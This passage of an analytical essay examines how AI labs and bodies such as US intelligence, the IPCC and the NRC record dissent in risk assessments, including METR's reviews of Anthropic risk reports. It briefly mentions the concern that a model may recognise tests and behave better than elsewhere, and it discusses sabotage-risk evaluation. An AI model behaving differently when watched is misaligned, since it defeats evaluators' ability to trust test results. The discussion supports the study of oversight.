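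**Worst expected loss.** The company finds the highest expected loss that any assessor gives for each action, and picks the action for which it is lowest. The highest is 40 for release and 10 for delay, so the company delays. This rule gives the same result as the previous one until the assessors also disagree about delay. If the first assessor expects a loss of 45 units from delay because a less careful competitor would win the customers, the highest expected loss for delay rises to 45 and the company releases the model, whereas it would still delay if the highest risk rating governed.

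Troffaes (2018) says in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* that the rule is appropriate for someone who cares only about the most pessimistic view. The rule can choose an option that is not best on anyone's view. In Troffaes's example, a coin's chance of landing heads is between 28% and 70%, and a person may choose one of six bets. The rule picks a bet that pays 2.35 whatever happens, but for every probability in that range, one of the other bets has a higher expected payoff.

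**One rule permits any act that is best on some view.** It comes from the philosopher Isaac Levi, whose *On Indeterminate Probabilities* (1974) calls an act "E-admissible" if it has the highest expected value according to at least one probability in the set. With delay at 10 units, both release and delay qualify. The rule assumes that every probability in the set is a permissible basis for action, and it often leaves the choice open.

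The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers the objection that sets of probabilities lead to paralysis by saying that one purpose of using a set is to represent options that can't be ranked. That is a good defence of the set as a description of what a panel believes, but the company still needs a way to choose. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) describes Levi's own solution, which is to break ties with a secondary concern for security. If that means preferring the permitted act with the smallest worst expected loss, the company delays. In Troffaes's example, the same tie-breaker would choose a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails over the guaranteed 2.35, because the bet is best for some of the probabilities.

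Levi's rule can also permit a bad series of decisions. Suppose a company delays one model on the second assessor's view, then releases an equally risky one on the first assessor's view. Each decision is E-admissible, but both assessors consider the pair a mistake, because one would have released both models and the other would have delayed both. A company can avoid this by using the same tie-breaker each time.

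*Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, notes that the worst-loss rule and Levi's rule both reject an option if another is better under every probability in the set. This explains the last column of the first table, where the delay cost is 50 and release is better under both probabilities.

### A limited release

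Companies often have more than two choices. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists gradual release and access for approved users among the alternatives. Suppose a limited release loses 7 units of benefits and reduces the harm from a catastrophe to 10 units.

| Option | Expected loss at 1% | Expected loss at 40% | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 1 | 40 | 40 |
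| Limited release | 7.1 | 11 | 11 |
| Delay | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Neither assessor considers the limited release best, so Levi's rule excludes it if the set contains only their two probabilities. If the set also includes every probability in between, as is usual in this theory, the rule permits the limited release, because it is the best option at probabilities between about 8% and 30%, although no one on the panel holds a probability in that range. "Maximality", another rule that Troffaes compares, rejects an option only if a single alternative beats it under every probability in the set. It would permit the limited release with either set.

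If the company minimises the worst expected loss, it will still choose delay, with a worst expected loss of 10 units compared with 11 for the limited release. That is a poor reason to dismiss the limited release, which is only 1 unit worse than delay by the second assessor's estimate and 2.9 units better by the first's. The company could instead compare each option with the one each assessor considers best. Full release is up to 30 units worse than an assessor's preferred option, delay is up to 9 units worse, and the limited release is up to 6.1 units worse. The limited release is therefore the best choice on that basis, although neither assessor would have chosen it alone.

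### Recording the decision separately

A decision record can cite a contested rating without changing it. Here is one for the original choice between release and delay.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | 1% and 40%, contested |
| Decision | Delay release |
| Decision-maker | The named executive responsible |
| Rule | Minimise the worst expected loss |
| Reason | Release could cost 40 units by one estimate; delay costs 10 |
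| Dissent from the decision | The first assessor would release now |
| What would change it | New test results, or a delay cost above 40 |
| Next review | A fixed date, or earlier if a test is completed |

It would be a mistake to record the decision as "risk: 40%, release delayed". That entry would turn the second assessor's estimate into the company's rating just because the company acted on it.

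A more detailed example is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting tests of whether AI models could help make chemical or biological weapons. Under the standard, developers should state any notable disagreements about the results, or state that there were none. For full credit, they must also explain how they dealt with any disagreements.

In the standard's invented sample report, most of the eight-member safety team rates the model "Medium Risk", but three members disagree. Three outside experts review the dispute and back the majority by two votes to one, though they accept that the dissenters' concerns are technically sound. The chief executive and chief safety officer keep the rating and respond to those concerns by adding monitoring and bringing the next evaluation forward.

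But the sample mixes several kinds of disagreement. Only one dissenter argues for a higher rating, as a precaution. Another wants four to six more weeks of testing before the company decides on a release. The third thinks the company should plan for the model to cross a capability threshold within three months. Reporting that three of eight disagreed makes the dispute about the current rating look larger than it is. Recording the rating, the forecast and the recommended action separately would avoid this.

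### Does every outlier get a veto?

Requiring a company to record every dissent lets one extreme assessor stop a release only if the decision rule gives assessors a veto. A rule that follows the highest credible rating comes close to giving them one. Levi's rule has the opposite weakness, since a single optimist can be enough to make release permissible.

At OpenAI, dissenters have little formal power. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends what to do, but the chief executive or someone they designate makes the final decision. That person can decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster", though the board can reverse the decision. Company leaders appoint the group's members and its chair. The chair makes any final decisions the group needs, so a recommendation could conceal a split unless the company also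 keeps the members' own ratings. Parts of this account may be out of date. According to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team and gave its duties to other groups.

Entry standards can limit the influence of careless outliers. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for outside reviewers who have experience with tests of dangerous capabilities, good reasons to be candid, and no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. None of these standards depends on what a reviewer concludes. A company that excluded people for giving extreme ratings would remove the disagreement it needed to know about. The standards also help only when a review takes place, and the policy requires one only if either a report covers a model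 capable of automating AI research and omits so much that readers can't judge the risk, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, asks for one.

Reviewers must also state which of the company's main claims they dispute, and why. If an assessor gives no reasons, the decision-maker can give the rating less weight but should not delete it, because people sometimes notice a danger before they can explain it.

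Someone must then decide, and it should be clear who. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide after receiving the internal feedback and any available outside feedback. Someone must still decide even when thresholds are written down. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) quotes one that asks for "a compelling argument" that a model does not significantly help individuals or small teams to cause a catastrophe, and someone has to judge whether the argument is compelling. Naming the decision-maker makes that person accountable, but a conflict of interest remains if they are also responsible for the company's revenue.

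A review date keeps the decision from becoming permanent by default. Anthropic promises a risk report every three to six months. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold. OpenAI also checks every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, but considers an update unnecessary if, for example, it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A contested rating is a good reason not to use that exception, since the same dispute may apply to the next model.

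If a review depends on a test, the test should be able to change someone's recommendation. Suppose again that a worrying result multiplies each assessor's odds by four, and that a reassuring one divides them by four. If delay costs 10, the first assessor would still favour release after one worrying result, which raises their probability from 1% to 3.9%. The second would still favour delay after one reassuring result, which lowers theirs from 40% to 14.3%, so the two would disagree whichever result came back. Two independent worrying results would raise the first assessor's probability to 13.9%, and two reassuring ones would lower the second's to 4.0%, enough in each case to change the recommendation. The company should therefore plan at least two such tests or find a more informative one.

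### Using disagreement as an excuse

A developer could also use the word "contested" to delay safeguards. If its policy requires them only once assessors agree that a model is dangerous, the developer can avoid acting by finding one sympathetic assessor. McCaslin and colleagues recall that the tobacco industry promoted smoking as safe for decades, using flawed research and selective funding of scientists. The same tactic would work well under a rule that required agreement.

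If a company leaves a model in use while it waits for the assessors to agree, it is following the first assessor's advice without having to defend it. The policy should therefore state in advance what happens during a dispute. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to pause development if a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, while it investigates whether other barriers would still prevent a catastrophe. The developer also promises to reduce the risk to "moderate levels", which the evaluation criticises as undefined. Without a definition, the developer can largely decide when it has done enough.

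Pausing automatically for every contested rating would be excessive. When delay causes a loss of 50 units, both assessors consider a pause the worse choice. It makes more sense to pause by default only when credible assessors recommend different actions, and to give the pause a review date.

Companies can also change their defaults. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level. The company substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The July version promises delays in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a highly capable model, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and no strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. That commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has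 a significant lead, and assessors could also dispute whether it has one.

A developer can commit to some duties that don't depend on the disputed rating. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, because it had already promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. People may disagree about that comparison too, but it is probably easier to judge than whether a model can automate research.

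## Consensus and recorded dissent in other institutions

Some public bodies that act on contested assessments have written rules for dissent. US intelligence agencies attach dissents to their joint estimates. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) rates the amount of evidence for a finding separately from how well that evidence agrees. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees challenge its decisions.

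| System | Who may dissent | Where the dissent appears | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| US intelligence estimates | Agencies | A footnote or passage in the estimate, which is usually classified | The estimate goes to the president and other officials with the dissent attached |
| IPCC reports | Authors, reviewers and governments | Rival interpretations in the text, a rating of "low agreement", or attached comments | Governments approve a summary line by line |
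| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Individual employees | A case file, which may become public | A panel reviews the case, a senior manager decides, and the employee can appeal |

### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

A National Intelligence Estimate is the US intelligence agencies' most authoritative joint judgement on a question. In 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence had the final say over the main text. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) explains that the agencies could not outvote the director but did not have to agree with him. An agency that failed to persuade its colleagues could write a dissenting footnote.

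In September 2002, while Congress was debating war, senators asked for an intelligence estimate on Iraq. The agencies approved it on October 1, less than three weeks after work began. The organisers skipped the usual review by outside experts to save time, and one organiser later told the committee's staff that the experts would only have been "an amen chorus".

The agencies disagreed about why Iraq had tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's nuclear experts, and the State Department's intelligence bureau thought they probably were not. The estimate attributed the first view to "most agencies", but this count included two agencies that collect intelligence without analysing all the sources. The agencies that did analyse all the sources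 were split two to two.

A few days later the CIA released a public version, known as the white paper.

| Disputed claim | Dissent in the classified estimate | What the public paper kept |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes were for a nuclear programme | Energy and State | "Some believe" they were for conventional weapons, with no agencies named |
| Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme | State | "Most analysts" thought so |
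| Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if left unchecked | State | Nothing |
| A new drone was probably meant to deliver biological weapons | Air Force intelligence, which thought it was mainly for reconnaissance | "Most analysts" thought so |

The Senate committee points out that the dissenters on the tubes and the drone were widely regarded as the leading experts on those subjects, which readers who saw only "some" or "most" could not have known.

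Officials left out the agencies' names because if Iraq learned that a US agency believed the tubes were for rockets, it would know that this was a plausible cover story. The concern was legitimate, but the white paper had already printed the conventional-weapons explanation, so withholding the names probably protected little.

The white paper also left out the agencies' doubts. Carnegie Endowment's *A Tale of Two Intelligence Estimates* (2004) found that it dropped "we judge" or "we assess" from five key findings and omitted a box listing the agencies' confidence in their judgements. "We judge Iraq has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents" (biological weapons) became a plain statement that Iraq had them. The official in charge told the Senate committee that he had avoided "we" for stylistic reasons, because he did not know whose name would be on the paper and the word might not refer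 to anyone. This illustrates how a consensus text can weaken accountability. But a paper without a named author can still express uncertainty, as a 1998 white paper did with phrases such as "Iraq probably".

The dissents reached some of the people deciding whether to go to war. A one-page summary for President George W. Bush in early October 2002 included the Energy and State Departments' view of the tubes. Members of Congress had access to the classified estimate, though few read all 92 pages, while the public had only the white paper.

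After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme and that the tubes were most likely for rockets, so the dissenters had been right on both points. But recording dissent doesn't help when everyone makes the same mistake, and the agencies had all wrongly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### The agencies' split on COVID-19

The intelligence agencies were more open about their disagreement over the origin of COVID-19. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which now coordinates them, gave the president and policymakers a classified assessment in 2021. It published a declassified version that October, according to Intelligence Community News' *ODNI releases declassified COVID-19 assessment*. Reason magazine reports that four agencies thought a natural origin more likely, one favoured a laboratory leak and three could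 not say.

By 2023 the Energy Department had joined the FBI in favouring a laboratory origin of COVID. The latest breakdown of the agencies' positions to become public is in a memo dated January 17, 2025, which a non-profit newsroom obtained through a lawsuit. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that the CIA had joined them. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which prepares joint estimates, still favoured a natural origin.

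The CIA had low confidence in its new position, and news reports at the time said it was not based on new intelligence. Two agencies had changed their confidence in some judgements because of new reporting, but ODNI blacked out their names. The memo mentions plans for an independent panel of outside experts, though it is unclear whether anyone set one up.

Most agencies can favour one view while most of their analysts favour another. For example, three agencies might have five analysts each. In two of them, three analysts favour a natural origin and two favour a laboratory leak, and in the third all five favour a leak. The agencies are split two to one for a natural origin, but the analysts are split nine to six for a leak.

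Disagreement inside an agency became a public issue in May 2026, when the CIA officer James Erdman testified to the Senate. According to U.S. Right to Know's *CIA whistleblower alleges COVID lab-leak findings were suppressed by agency*, Erdman said that CIA analysts had repeatedly concluded between 2021 and 2023 that a laboratory origin was most likely, and that managers had suppressed or altered their findings. The chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee complained that Congress had never been told. Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* quotes the CIA's description of the hearing as "dishonest political theater", but the agency also repeated its view that a leak was most likely. Erdman's allegation is unproven, but if it is true, the footnotes could not have recorded the analysts' view, because only agencies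 can write them.

In June 2026 ODNI, which had published the split, instead said in a statement in *Press Releases 2026* (2026) that US-funded research in Wuhan was "now widely viewed as the source" of a leak that started the pandemic. It released 67 documents with this claim. DiResta (2026) reviewed the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove* and found no intelligence assessment that supported the claim. The documents showed officials debating the evidence and consulting experts with opposing views. Anyone who had seen the 2025 memo could also have checked "widely viewed" against the four agencies on the other side.

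The agencies' underlying evidence is still largely secret. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, November 2026) reported that a retired CIA officer disputed ODNI's claim that it could not release more.

### Evidence and agreement at the IPCC

The United Nations established the IPCC in 1988 to review research on climate change for governments. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes how IPCC authors reach agreement by discussion instead of voting. If they cannot agree, they use standard terms for uncertainty and may describe the competing interpretations.

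Since 2010 the IPCC has asked its authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. "Robust evidence, low agreement" means that many good studies conflict, so researchers need to find out why. "Limited evidence, high agreement" means that the few existing studies point the same way, but one new study could change the conclusion, so researchers need more studies. A contested rating and shared uncertainty also need different responses.

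Authors can then combine the two ratings into a single level of confidence, from very low to very high. This loses the distinction again, because "medium confidence" may describe either case. The IPCC's 2014 summary on reducing emissions printed both ratings for most findings, but its 2021 summary on the physical science mostly gave only the confidence level.

The agreement rating is the author team's joint judgement of how consistent the research is, not a count of the authors' opinions. An author who thinks the team has misread the research therefore needs another way to say so. Bommasani writes that the reports attach dissenting comments from authors and reviewers. This keeps the dissent on record, but a minister is unlikely to look for these comments.

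Ministers and their advisers are more likely to read the Summary for Policymakers. Governments edit it line by line, and the scientists can veto changes that misrepresent the science.

The treatment of ice sheets in the summary of the IPCC's 2007 report led to a well-known objection to the panel's pursuit of consensus. The summary projected that sea levels would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range left out any future acceleration in the flow of ice from Greenland and Antarctica, because the authors thought it was too poorly understood to estimate. They explained this in the text, but readers could easily take 59 centimetres for the worst case.

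Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues criticised this approach later that year in *The Limits of Consensus*. They argued that emphasising consensus draws attention to expected outcomes, and that numerical estimates then fix those outcomes in policymakers' minds. Governments also need to know about the extreme possibilities that a consensus may leave out. They wanted the IPCC to give observations and evidence from past climates comparable weight to computer models, which represented the ice sheets poorly.

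Leaving the ice out of the range in effect treated an unknown contribution as zero. The IPCC's 2021 summary handled this better. For very high emissions, it gave a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, and added that a rise approaching 2 metres could not be ruled out. By marking the higher figure "low confidence", the panel could include the extreme case without first agreeing how probable it was.

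### Differing opinions at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

At the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates US nuclear power plants, a single employee can start a formal dispute. Staff who object to a draft can refuse to endorse it, and their written reasons go with it to the manager who has to sign. To challenge an established decision, they can file a "differing professional opinion". A panel of three, including one member chosen from names the employee suggests, reviews it, and a senior manager decides. The employee can appeal to a higher official.

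Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, used this procedure in 2013. He argued that newly studied faults nearby could shake the plant harder than its licence allowed for, and that the plant should shut down until the operator showed it was safe. The panel disagreed, a senior manager rejected the opinion in May 2014, and the agency's top staff official rejected his appeal that September. The agency then published the file.

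Peck's dissent reached people with the power to act on it, but the plant kept running. A single case doesn't show how often dissenters succeed, or how many employees keep quiet because their own managers will judge the complaint. But the procedure does require a written answer. In the Iraq estimate, the Air Force could explain why it disagreed about the drone, but nobody had to explain why the other agencies were not persuaded.

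### Removing disagreement as an ethical and epistemic risk

In *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, the philosophers Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025) apply similar concerns to AI development. They use the term "perspectival homogenization" for any step that unjustifiably suppresses relevant disagreement. Such a step could be a majority vote that deletes the minority's answers, an average that weakens them, or a selection process that never recruits people who would have disagreed.

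Fazelpour and Fleisher argue that hiding disagreement does both epistemic harm (to what people know) and ethical harm. When two well-informed people disagree, each has a reason to be less confident, so a developer who hides the disagreement makes a result look more reliable than it is. Disagreement also pushes people to give reasons and look for flaws in the other side's case. The ethical harm arises because the outvoted people may belong to the group that a mistake would hurt. They cite systems that wrongly flagged posts in African American English as toxic. Outvoting the assessors who know the dialect makes the labels less accurate and treats its speakers unfairly.

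The argument applies to questions of fact as well as matters of taste. In one of their examples, an evaluator notices a privacy risk that colleagues miss, because she knows of other datasets that an attacker could combine with the AI's output. A majority vote would discard her answer as an outlier, although it is the only correct one.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also criticize having assessors work alone, because people who never see one another's reasons can't learn from them. This need not conflict with the experiments on conformity if assessors record independent ratings before they exchange reasons. Fazelpour and Fleisher report that people in socially similar groups tend to overestimate how much knowledge they share and to hold back objections, so the choice of assessors matters too.

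They accept that some minority views don't deserve to be preserved, and that giving outliers equal space would be misleading when a consensus is justified. But somebody has to decide which disagreements are relevant, and a majority may be too quick to dismiss the ones it dislikes. That is another reason to record even weak objections, whatever weight they get in the decision.

### The case for consensus

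A consensus gives people who have to act a common starting point. Ministers can't read thousands of climate studies, and if they each relied on a different scientist, they could spend a summit arguing about the facts. Bommasani links the IPCC's six major reports to international agreements such as the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Governments also approve the IPCC's summaries, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the contents later in climate negotiations.

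When a respected body states what most experts believe, it also becomes harder to manufacture doubt as the tobacco industry did. Published dissent gives people who want to create doubt material to use. DiResta describes how the 2026 COVID-19 release presented ordinary processes, including disagreement between intelligence analysts, as signs of a conspiracy. A company that publishes its safety team's arguments could see them presented in a similar way.

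These are good reasons to state a majority view clearly, but they don't require hiding the minority view. A consensus is more informative when people were free to reject it. Suppose six agencies review a claim, and each has a 5% chance of dissenting if the claim is true and a 30% chance if it is false. If their judgements are independent, all six will agree 0.95⁶ = 74% of the time when the claim is true and 0.7⁶ = 12% of the time when it is false. Their agreement therefore multiplies the odds that the claim is true by about six. If the procedure always produces agreement, the odds don't change.

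The real gain will be smaller when agencies share sources and assumptions, because their judgments are then not independent. For example, US agencies wrongly agreed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The Senate committee found that the CIA trains new analysts to question assumptions, but that this seemed to be the first lesson they neglected.

### A proposal for AI researchers

Bommasani proposes something like the IPCC for AI research, with NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, organising a scientific consensus on AI policy. Many groups produce evidence about AI, and the *International AI Safety Report* brings much of it together, but Bommasani argues that no established process helps researchers reach agreement. NeurIPS has the reputation and attendance to run such a process, with more than 16,000 people there in person in 2024.

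The proposed topics are fairly technical. Researchers could try to agree on which tests of AI models are reliable, since the EU's AI Act requires "state of the art" evaluations without settling which ones qualify. They could also discuss how to decide which models a law should cover. A US executive order under President Biden used a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations during training. Some researchers support such thresholds, some consider them a poor guide to risk, and some would combine them with other measures.

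Bommasani suggests starting with a permanent working group, a category for papers that help build consensus, and public debates with surveys before and after the conference.

One objection is that AI experts are too divided. Some expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027, while others regard it as an important but normal technology. Bommasani has three replies:

- Researchers should try before they give up, because climate scientists also disagreed vehemently at first.
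- People who disagree about the main question can still find common ground. For example, those worried about present harms and those worried about future ones can both support better measurement.
- Experts can agree on how to reduce an uncertainty. Many accept that the risk of releasing a model openly should be judged by how much it adds to existing risks, even though they disagree about how much that is.

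The second and third replies are persuasive, but they are about agreement on methods. Two assessors could agree on all the methods and still put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and 40%. The comparison with climate science is weaker, because climate scientists could check their models against a long record of temperatures, and AI catastrophes have no such record. The IPCC's process is also too slow to copy directly, since it publishes a major report only about every five years and AI models change much faster.

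Bommasani does not propose forcing a consensus. The paper praises the IPCC for reporting disagreements honestly and acknowledges the criticism by Oppenheimer and colleagues. It also notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks, the ones that people seeking consensus are most likely to play down.

Two other parts of the proposal are more doubtful. NeurIPS depends heavily on money from AI companies, which have an interest in the policies under discussion. Bommasani thinks the conference can manage this as it manages conflicts of interest in reviewing papers, but a conference can't do without its main funders as easily as a reviewer with a conflict can step aside. Bommasani also worries that parallel efforts would fragment the consensus. For assessing risk, though, a second panel is useful because it shows whether a different group of experts would reach the same conclusion. The United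 Nations has since created its own scientific panel on AI, partly modelled on the IPCC, so a comparison may be possible.

The surveys would be the easiest part to try, provided NeurIPS asked the same people both times and published both sets of answers.

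## Disagreement in published AI safety reports

US intelligence agencies can attach a footnote to an estimate they dispute, but AI companies have no standard place for an outside assessor's dissent. The nearest equivalent is a series of reviews by METR, an evaluator that accepted Anthropic's "very low" rating for Claude Opus 4.6 but found the company's evidence inadequate. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews, dated from October 2025 to November 2026, of Anthropic's risk reports, which present the company's case for how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

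### Four judgements in one review

A reviewer of a risk report can assess at least four things: how high the risk is, whether the evidence is adequate, whether the argument supports the conclusion, and whether the model has crossed a threshold. The reviewer can agree with the report on some of these and disagree on others, so "METR agrees with Anthropic" may be true about the level of risk and false about the adequacy of the evidence.

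The table separates METR's answers in its four reviews on sabotage and automated research.

| Review | Level of risk | Adequacy of the evidence | Strength of the argument | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025: sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that it was low | Relied partly on non-public material | A disagreement slightly lowered METR's confidence | Not at issue |
| March 2026: sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it was low | Mostly clear, with more analysis needed in places | Concerns about undetected misbehaviour and tests the model may have recognised | Not at issue |
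| May 2026: automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 | Agreed that it was very low | Inadequate | Significant problems with rigour | No separate verdict in METR's summary |
| November 2026: automated research by the models of July 15 | Agreed that it was low | Relied on private data that readers can't check | "Roughly two" would have described the speed-up better than "less than two" | Plausible that the models had crossed it |

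"Sabotage" here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk as very low but not negligible for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, in a report it wrote partly as practice for duties its policy might impose later. METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low, but said that its main reservation slightly reduced METR's confidence. An objection is more useful when the assessor says how much it matters, because readers can't otherwise tell whether it is minor or a reason to reject the rating.

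Anthropic also argued that its assessment would apply to future models within a stated scope. This saves work, but a reviewer's agreement can end up attached to a model the reviewer has never seen. A record should separate the models the reviewer assessed from those the company says are similar enough.

By March 2026 the model under review was Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented". One of its concerns was that a model may notice when it is being tested and behave better than it does elsewhere, which would make good test results weaker evidence of good behaviour. METR could still accept a low risk rating because this concern makes the rating less certain but does not show that the risk is high. METR also had its own evidence, including estimates of the length of software tasks the model could complete.

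### The May 2026 review

Anthropic based the "very low" rating in its February 2026 report partly on a survey of staff who used the model. In its review, published on May 8, METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk.

METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. It added that its earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one.

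The small sample matters far more than the miscount, as an invented example shows. Suppose ten employees receive the survey, nine answer that the model can't automate their work, and one leaves the question blank. The company reports "none of ten" instead of "none of nine". If the nine were a random sample, the 95% upper limit on the share of their colleagues who think the model can automate their work would be 28%. With ten real answers, it would be 26%.

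But the person who left the answer blank may not be typical. They might have skipped the question because they were unsure, or because their answer would have been awkward for the company. Recording the blank as a "no" could remove the only sign of doubt in the survey. Asking them would take a single message.

METR's more fundamental objection to the argument was that Anthropic had concentrated on whether the model could fully automate research, and so missed the possibility that AI would speed research up substantially before then. A tool that halves the time every experiment takes could roughly double a laboratory's pace without replacing anyone. A survey limited to full automation would not detect this. Six months later, the speed of research was the main point in dispute.

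METR accepted the rating because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. METR's agreement in May supports the claim that the risk was very low, but it doesn't show that Anthropic had good enough grounds to say so in February. A company that reaches the right answer with a weak survey could reach the wrong one by using the same survey on a stronger model. Somebody would probably have noticed if customers had automated a whole field of research, but a company that did it internally might have kept quiet, so the lack of public reports is weaker evidence about internal use.

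METR recommended a larger sample, different framing, finer answer options and other evidence that could give earlier warning. Someone who knew only that METR had accepted the rating would have been unlikely to guess this. If they had known only that METR found the report inadequate, they might have concluded that METR considered the model dangerous.

### The November 2026 review

Anthropic's next report came out on August 14, 2026. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

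These positions are compatible. An early warning threshold is meant to be crossed before a model becomes dangerous, so a model can cross it while the risk is still low. A single overall verdict from METR would have had to leave out one of the two positions.

Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) describes two conditions for meeting the threshold in Anthropic's July 2026 policy. Overall progress in AI capabilities must be running, or be about to run, at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report, so comparing a verdict from February with one from August requires checking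 the threshold behind each.

People described the same company's position relative to this threshold in several ways between August and November.

| Who | What they wrote | Where it puts the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | AI makes research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" | Below 2 |
| Anthropic, private report | A central estimate just under 2, more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" | Probably below 2, but unsure |
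| METR, November review | Plausible that the July models had crossed the threshold | Unsure |
| Anthropic, share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold | Below it, but close |
| Cotra, in a personal capacity | The company appears to have crossed it already | At or above 2 |

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the two versions of Anthropic's report. METR calculated from the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". That seems right, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is 1.5%, far smaller than any plausible error in measuring the speed of research. "Not yet by a factor of 2" was consistent with the central estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was.

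A reader of the two public documents would call the threshold contested, since Anthropic put itself below a factor of 2 and METR thought the models might have crossed it. When the private wording is included, the case looks more like shared uncertainty, because both assessors thought the true figure could be on either side of 2. Much of the apparent disagreement came from how Anthropic summarised its own view.

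The factor of 2 may also have referred to different comparisons. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic did not believe its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The threshold, as Cotra describes it, compares today's progress with past progress. The two comparisons can give different answers even when everyone accepts the same measurements.

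In its companion study of Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises these figures.

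If the old rate of progress is 1, the new rate is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then the rate without that contribution would be 1.2. AI therefore makes progress 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast. By this calculation, Anthropic has reached a factor of 2 compared with its past rate, but not compared with the same work without AI. The figures describe October, not July, and the calculation ignores whatever AI contributed to the old rate. Still, it shows that a clearer rubric might settle part of the dispute without new evidence.

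The rest of the disagreement comes from uncertainty about the measurements. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of benchmark scores, METR estimated a speed-up of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. It suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of its competitors. These estimates are too uncertain to establish with confidence whether the company's speed-up was above or below 2.

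METR's staff did not all agree either. Brinsa reports that "most METR staff who worked on the assessment" judged the rate to be about twice as fast. This wording is better than "METR believes", which would hide the disagreement. Printing the numbers would be better still, because "most" could describe a panel with one mild dissenter or one that was almost evenly split, and the dissenters could have thought the figure too high or too low.

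Cotra's post is a good example of keeping a personal view separate from an employer's. Cotra works at METR but did not work on the project or see the unredacted report, and wrote that the opinions were not METR's. METR's verdict and Cotra's do not count as two independent assessments, since Cotra's was largely a reading of METR's public report.

### How dissent disappears before readers see it

Part of the loss happens when other people summarise a report. Compare these accounts of METR's main estimate.

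| Account | What readers learn | What has gone |
|---|---|---|
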